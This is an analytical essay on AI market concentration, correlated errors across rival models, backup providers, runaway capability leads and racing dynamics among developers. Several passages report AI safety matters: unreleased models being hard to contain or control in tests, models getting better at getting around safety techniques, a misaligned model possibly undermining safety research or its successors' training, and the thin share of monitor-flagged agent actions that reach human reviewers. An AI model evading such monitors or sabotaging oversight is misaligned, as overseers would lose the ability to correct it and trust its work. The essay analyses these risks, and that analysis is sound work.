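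The staff said the deals could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for the partners to change cloud companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals couldn't get. The study didn't find that any of the deals broke the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

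The concern about switching looks stronger now than it did then. When Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that minimum is now $44.9 billion. The concern about exclusivity looks weaker, since all three large clouds sell Claude.

### Why the concentration index ignores these ties

The HHI treats every company as fully independent, even if one owns part of another. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed an adjustment in 2000. When Gemini takes a customer from Claude, Google gains the profit on that customer but loses 13.4% of the profit Anthropic would have made, through its shares. Google therefore has slightly less reason to cut Gemini's price. Under Cournot's assumptions, its margin becomes:

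Google's margin = (Google's share + 0.134 × Anthropic's share) / ε

Averaged over the whole market, Google's stake in Anthropic adds 0.134 × Google's share × Anthropic's share to the concentration index. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic received 55% of API spending in 2026 and Google 9%, so the stake adds 66 points to a score of 4,067. A full merger would add 990 points. Measured by web visits in October, the stake adds 39 points.

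The stake alone should therefore barely affect prices. But this adjustment covers only the incentive to compete less hard. Under the American merger guidelines, regulators also consider whether a minority stake gives the investor influence over the rival or access to its confidential information. Google's shares have no votes, but Google can see what Anthropic charges on Google's marketplace.

The index also leaves out shared suppliers. Suppose three providers have 40%, 30% and 30% of a market, which gives a score of 3,400. If the two largest run on the same cloud and the third runs on another, 70% of the market depends on one cloud company and 30% on the other. The score for the cloud companies is then 5,800, and it would still be about 5,556 if the three providers had equal shares.

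### When rival models make the same mistakes

Two providers with no shared suppliers or owners could still give the same wrong answer. Their models learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's answers through distillation. The chance that two models both fail on a request depends on how often each fails and on how strongly their failures go together. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then:

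chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same requests. If each of two models fails on 1% of requests, both fail on 100 requests in a million when the failures are unrelated, and on 5,050 in a million when the correlation is 0.5.

Adding more models may not help much. Suppose each model fails on 1% of requests, and the correlation exists because all models give the same answer on half of requests and fail independently on the other half. Ten models would then all fail together on about 0.5% of requests, almost the same rate as two models.

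Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system, or on systems with shared parts, algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate staff. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, and the firm that chooses second loses the benefit of an independent judgement. They proved that using the algorithm can be the best choice for each firm even when both would hire better people if neither used it.

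When employers' models share errors, every employer can reject the same job applicant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. In the two-model example above, the ratio is about 50. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. The effect of sharing an underlying model was mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Two companies that build on Claude may therefore have fewer failures in common than their shared model suggests.

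Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial image, speech and text systems sold by competing companies. Every system failed on some of the same inputs. When one company improved its product, the gains went mostly to people whom a competitor's product already served correctly, and did little for people whom all the products failed.

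*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors across companies.

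This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't the correlation in the formula. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the tests' official answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right one and be marked wrong, which would make better models' errors look more alike than they are.

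Two models that are each right 90% of the time will usually agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model asked to grade others gave higher marks to those that resembled it. Companies that use one provider's model to check another's may therefore get an overly favourable report.

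Different models also produce similar creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

Providers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the 2026 models make fewer mistakes. This makes shared failures rarer, but by much less than if the failures were unrelated. If each model in the example failed 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, joint failures would become a hundred times rarer with no correlation, but only about ten times rarer with a correlation of 0.5.

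### What a second provider protects against

A second provider is most useful when the problem originates with the first. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down together for more than four hours a year. A customer worried about outages should check where each provider runs its models. It should also reserve some capacity in advance, since many other customers will be trying to switch at the same time.

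A second provider also helps if the first raises its prices, closes the customer's account or withdraws a model, or if a government restricts it, as the American government did when it blacklisted Anthropic early in 2026. A customer that has already tested another model can move work to it sooner. Buying Claude from both Amazon and Google protects against a failure at one cloud company, but it gives much less protection in these other cases because the customer still depends on Anthropic's decisions and on the same model.

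| Problem | Same model from a second cloud | Second provider on the same cloud | Second provider on another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at one cloud company | Protects | Doesn't protect | Protects |
| Price rise or closed account at one provider | Mostly doesn't protect | Protects | Protects |
| Mistake that only one model makes | Doesn't protect | Protects if someone compares answers | Protects if someone compares answers |
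| Mistake that both models make | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |
| Worldwide shortage of memory or packaging | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

Comparing two models' answers costs roughly twice as much as using one model and catches only some mistakes. If each model fails 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model is right in about half of the cases where the first is wrong, and the disagreement alerts the customer. In the other half, both are wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, the comparison does not reveal the error. A different kind of check can catch some of these errors. For an invoice, ordinary software can add up the lines and compare the sum with the total that both models reported.

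## Capability leads and the safety cost of racing

Switching to a second provider works only while its models are nearly as good as the first provider's. If one developer pulled far ahead, its customers could switch only to much worse models.

By public measures, no provider has such a lead. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level on its index of many benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind those two. The top model can also change quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on October 28, and Fable 5.2 had replaced it by mid-November.

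Market shares move much more slowly than capability leads. xAI's models ranked near the top long before many businesses paid for them. Any provider that pulled ahead would face customers' existing contracts and habits, so its share would rise long after it took the lead. Shares also change for reasons largely unrelated to capability, such as where Google puts the Gemini button.

### Models that nobody can buy

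Benchmark rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, based on more than two dozen sources. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

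Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company.

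The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't measure the gap, so outsiders can't tell which company is ahead. But the existence of two companies with such models is weak evidence against a single company being far ahead.

If the companies kept their best models to themselves, market shares would reflect competition only in second-best products. Rivals would also lose one way of catching up, because they can't distil a model whose answers they never see.

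A developer could lose market share while its capability lead grew, so an outsider watching only sales could think it was in decline. Suppose it uses 70% of its chips to serve customers and 30% for research, then moves to an even split. It can serve 29% fewer requests, but it has two thirds more computing power for research.

### How a lead of months could last

The usual worry about a runaway lead is that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages, from people writing code on laptops, through chatbots that wrote short snippets, to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It gives no date for "closing the loop", the stage when agents could build and train the next models themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%,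 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Suppose two developers use the same methods, but the follower started three months after the leader. Each takes six months to build its first generation of models. In one case, each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before, because better models do more of the research. In the other, each later generation takes 20% longer, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

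| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage if generations get faster | Leader's advantage if generations get slower |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 generations | 0.5 generations |
| 24 | 1.8 generations | 0.3 generations |
| 27 | 3.1 generations | 0.3 generations |

The follower is three months behind throughout. With accelerating research, those three months come to contain more and more progress.

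This arithmetic can't hold indefinitely, because the leader in the faster case would complete infinitely many generations by month 30. Something would slow the leader down, and the follower would then reach the same point three months later. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use its brief advantage to take something rivals couldn't get back, such as most of the available computing power or control over what they are allowed to build.

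Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the best public evidence of how much AI research AI itself performs. It also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

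"Led" is the level just below full autonomy on a scale that Epoch AI designed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. No kind of work counted as fully autonomous, but more than 90% counted as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

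The measurement is not independent, because the company's own model graded its own share of the work. The jump since February may also look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from just below the threshold to above it at once. Even so, only a very large grading error could explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%.

If the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of Anthropic's total research time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast, a gain of 35% rather than 26%. The real gain could be larger, since Claude helps with most of the other tasks too, or smaller, since people still have to supervise Claude.

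Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as staking the business on this feedback and concludes that the company won't slow down by itself. The prospectus also warns investors that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure how aligned they are.

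People already check very little of what Anthropic's agents do directly. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that a second system, which examines actions afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer.

### What could close the gap

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to expect the slower column of the table. Easy improvements come first, and if each new one takes more effort than the last, AI researchers have to become better just to maintain the pace of progress. The main disagreement about runaway leads is whether they will improve fast enough. The 26% figure doesn't settle this, because it measures who does the research and not how much each hour of research yields.

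Computing power also limits how fast a leader can advance. Developers must test proposed training methods in experiments, and better thinking does not make the chips run faster. If half the time behind each advance is spent waiting for experiments, instantaneous thinking would only double the pace. A leader could partly offset this limit by running smaller or better-chosen experiments. It could also buy more chips, but every developer relies on the same few suppliers, and a new factory takes years to build.

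Leaks would help followers directly. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and a thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once, though they would still need enough chips to run it. Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation but not from theft, and a model that does the leader's research would be very valuable to a thief.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's forecasts, doubts that the loop leads where Anthropic suggests. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he accepts that AI has become a useful coding tool but argues that matching people at everything will require new ideas, not just faster code. The Riemann proof counts against the view that current systems can't produce new ideas, at least in mathematics. A runaway lead also doesn't require matching people at everything, because a developer whose models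 only halved the time between generations could leave its rivals behind.

### Why more rivals could mean less caution

Close rivals could be a danger as well as a protection, because a developer that fears losing its place may spend less time on testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this risk, in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI.

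Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

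Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is:

x × s × e / μ

The cost is extra risk in the races it would have won anyway. With equal teams that happens one time in n, so the cost is x/n. Teams go on cutting until the two are equal, which gives:

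s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a single team is completely safe, but the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. The second competitor raises the risk the most, just as it lowers prices the most in Cournot's theory.

The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. If the best team leads the runner-up by Δ, the runner-up can win only by being less careful than the leader by at least Δ. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still gives the runner-up no reason to do this, which is s = Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. The risk of disaster therefore rises as the lead shrinks, and with full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes a 90% risk.

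The table shows the chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1). When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest. When μ is 10, skill can matter up to ten times as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
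| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. It can make the race safer only when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams than when there are fewer. Merging teams or reducing the enmity between them lowers the risk in most cases.

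Leaderboards push the AI industry towards the case where everyone's capability is known. The November tie at the top of Epoch's index reassures customers who fear a monopoly, but in this model a tie is when the leader is most likely to lose its lead by being careful. Unreleased models keep some capability private. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and teams that don't trust one another will struggle to agree to slow down.

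The numbers aren't forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, no regulator, and no customer who would pay for a safer product. It also assumes that precautions always slow a company down. Real providers sell many models, and a company whose product leaks customers' data can expect to lose some customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. This competition works best for faults that customers can see. A business can count wrong invoices, but it can't easily tell which provider is less likely to cause a rare catastrophe.

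Shifts in market share, such as users moving from ChatGPT to Gemini, don't change n, the number of companies racing. Fragmentation affects n when it gives a new developer enough revenue to reach the frontier or keeps a frontier developer from closing.

### One project or several

If rivalry causes the danger, merging the rivals seems an obvious remedy, and some people have proposed a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

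The simplest argument for merging Western frontier AI projects is that each separate project is another chance for something to go wrong. If every project independently has a 5% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23%. This argument assumes that the merged project would be no riskier than each of the five. Supporters expect it to be safer because it would have no Western competitor to outrun, and because it could combine its members' chips, build a larger lead over China, and spend part of that lead on safety work.

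Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most careful examination of these claims, tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models cheaply to keep their customers, which spreads the technology's benefits.

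A single project could promise to share access and submit to outside checks, but those promises would be government policy, which a government can abandon more easily than it can escape pressure from a competitor. A small group could also more easily build secret loyalties to itself into the project's models, because fewer independent experts could detect them. In the worst case, this could help someone seize power permanently.

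Forethought doubts the expected safety gains too. China might respond to a merger by pooling its own developers and trying harder to steal the weights, so the American lead might not grow. A big project could also be slow and bureaucratic. One security system is easier to defend than five, but a more valuable target attracts more serious attacks.

The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which Forethought puts below 10%, lower than many people do. Forethought accepts that a higher estimate could reverse the conclusion. It also thinks good regulation could restrain several competing companies, which is hard to be confident about. Rivals may also not sell their best models, and Mills describes a debate about this inside OpenAI and Anthropic. A market with several secretive developers would have more independent centres of power than a single project, but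 the public would get less of the access that Forethought counts as a benefit of competition.

Forethought doesn't expect costs to force a merger. If revenue is more than twice the cost of developing a model, two projects can split the customers and both survive. If one project gains a runaway lead, Forethought suggests outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, along with duties to rivals and customers. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

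Algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so that tenth is roughly 15 months of progress, or less if computing also grows. If AI-driven research made progress ten times faster, the same rule would limit the lead to six or seven weeks. A rule written as a multiple of computing therefore tightens as progress speeds up. However, selling near-frontier weights to several companies gives thieves more places to steal them from.

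### Rivalry and safety promises in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions.

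This is close to what the racing model predicts, since Kaplan's reason only makes sense if there are rivals. It is one case, though, and the company also cited politics. His argument has some force, because if Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, the frontier would move almost as fast and customers would have one fewer cautious supplier. But every rival can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

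Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies must slow improvement so that safety work could keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Karpf agrees that it is dangerous for a few unregulated companies to race for market share and investors' money, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that fixes everyone's position, even if the concern behind the rule is sincere.

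In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several independent organisations without waiting for a law. That makes its conduct easier to check but doesn't by itself slow development.

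A joint slowdown is easier to arrange among three leading companies than among ten, for the same reason that three can more easily collude to keep prices high. Competition law makes no general exception for well-meant agreements to hold back products, so companies have a practical reason to want the government to set the limit. The limit would also have to cover developers of open models. The best Chinese open model was only about three months behind in December, so an American slowdown lasting longer than that could put a developer outside the agreement in the lead.
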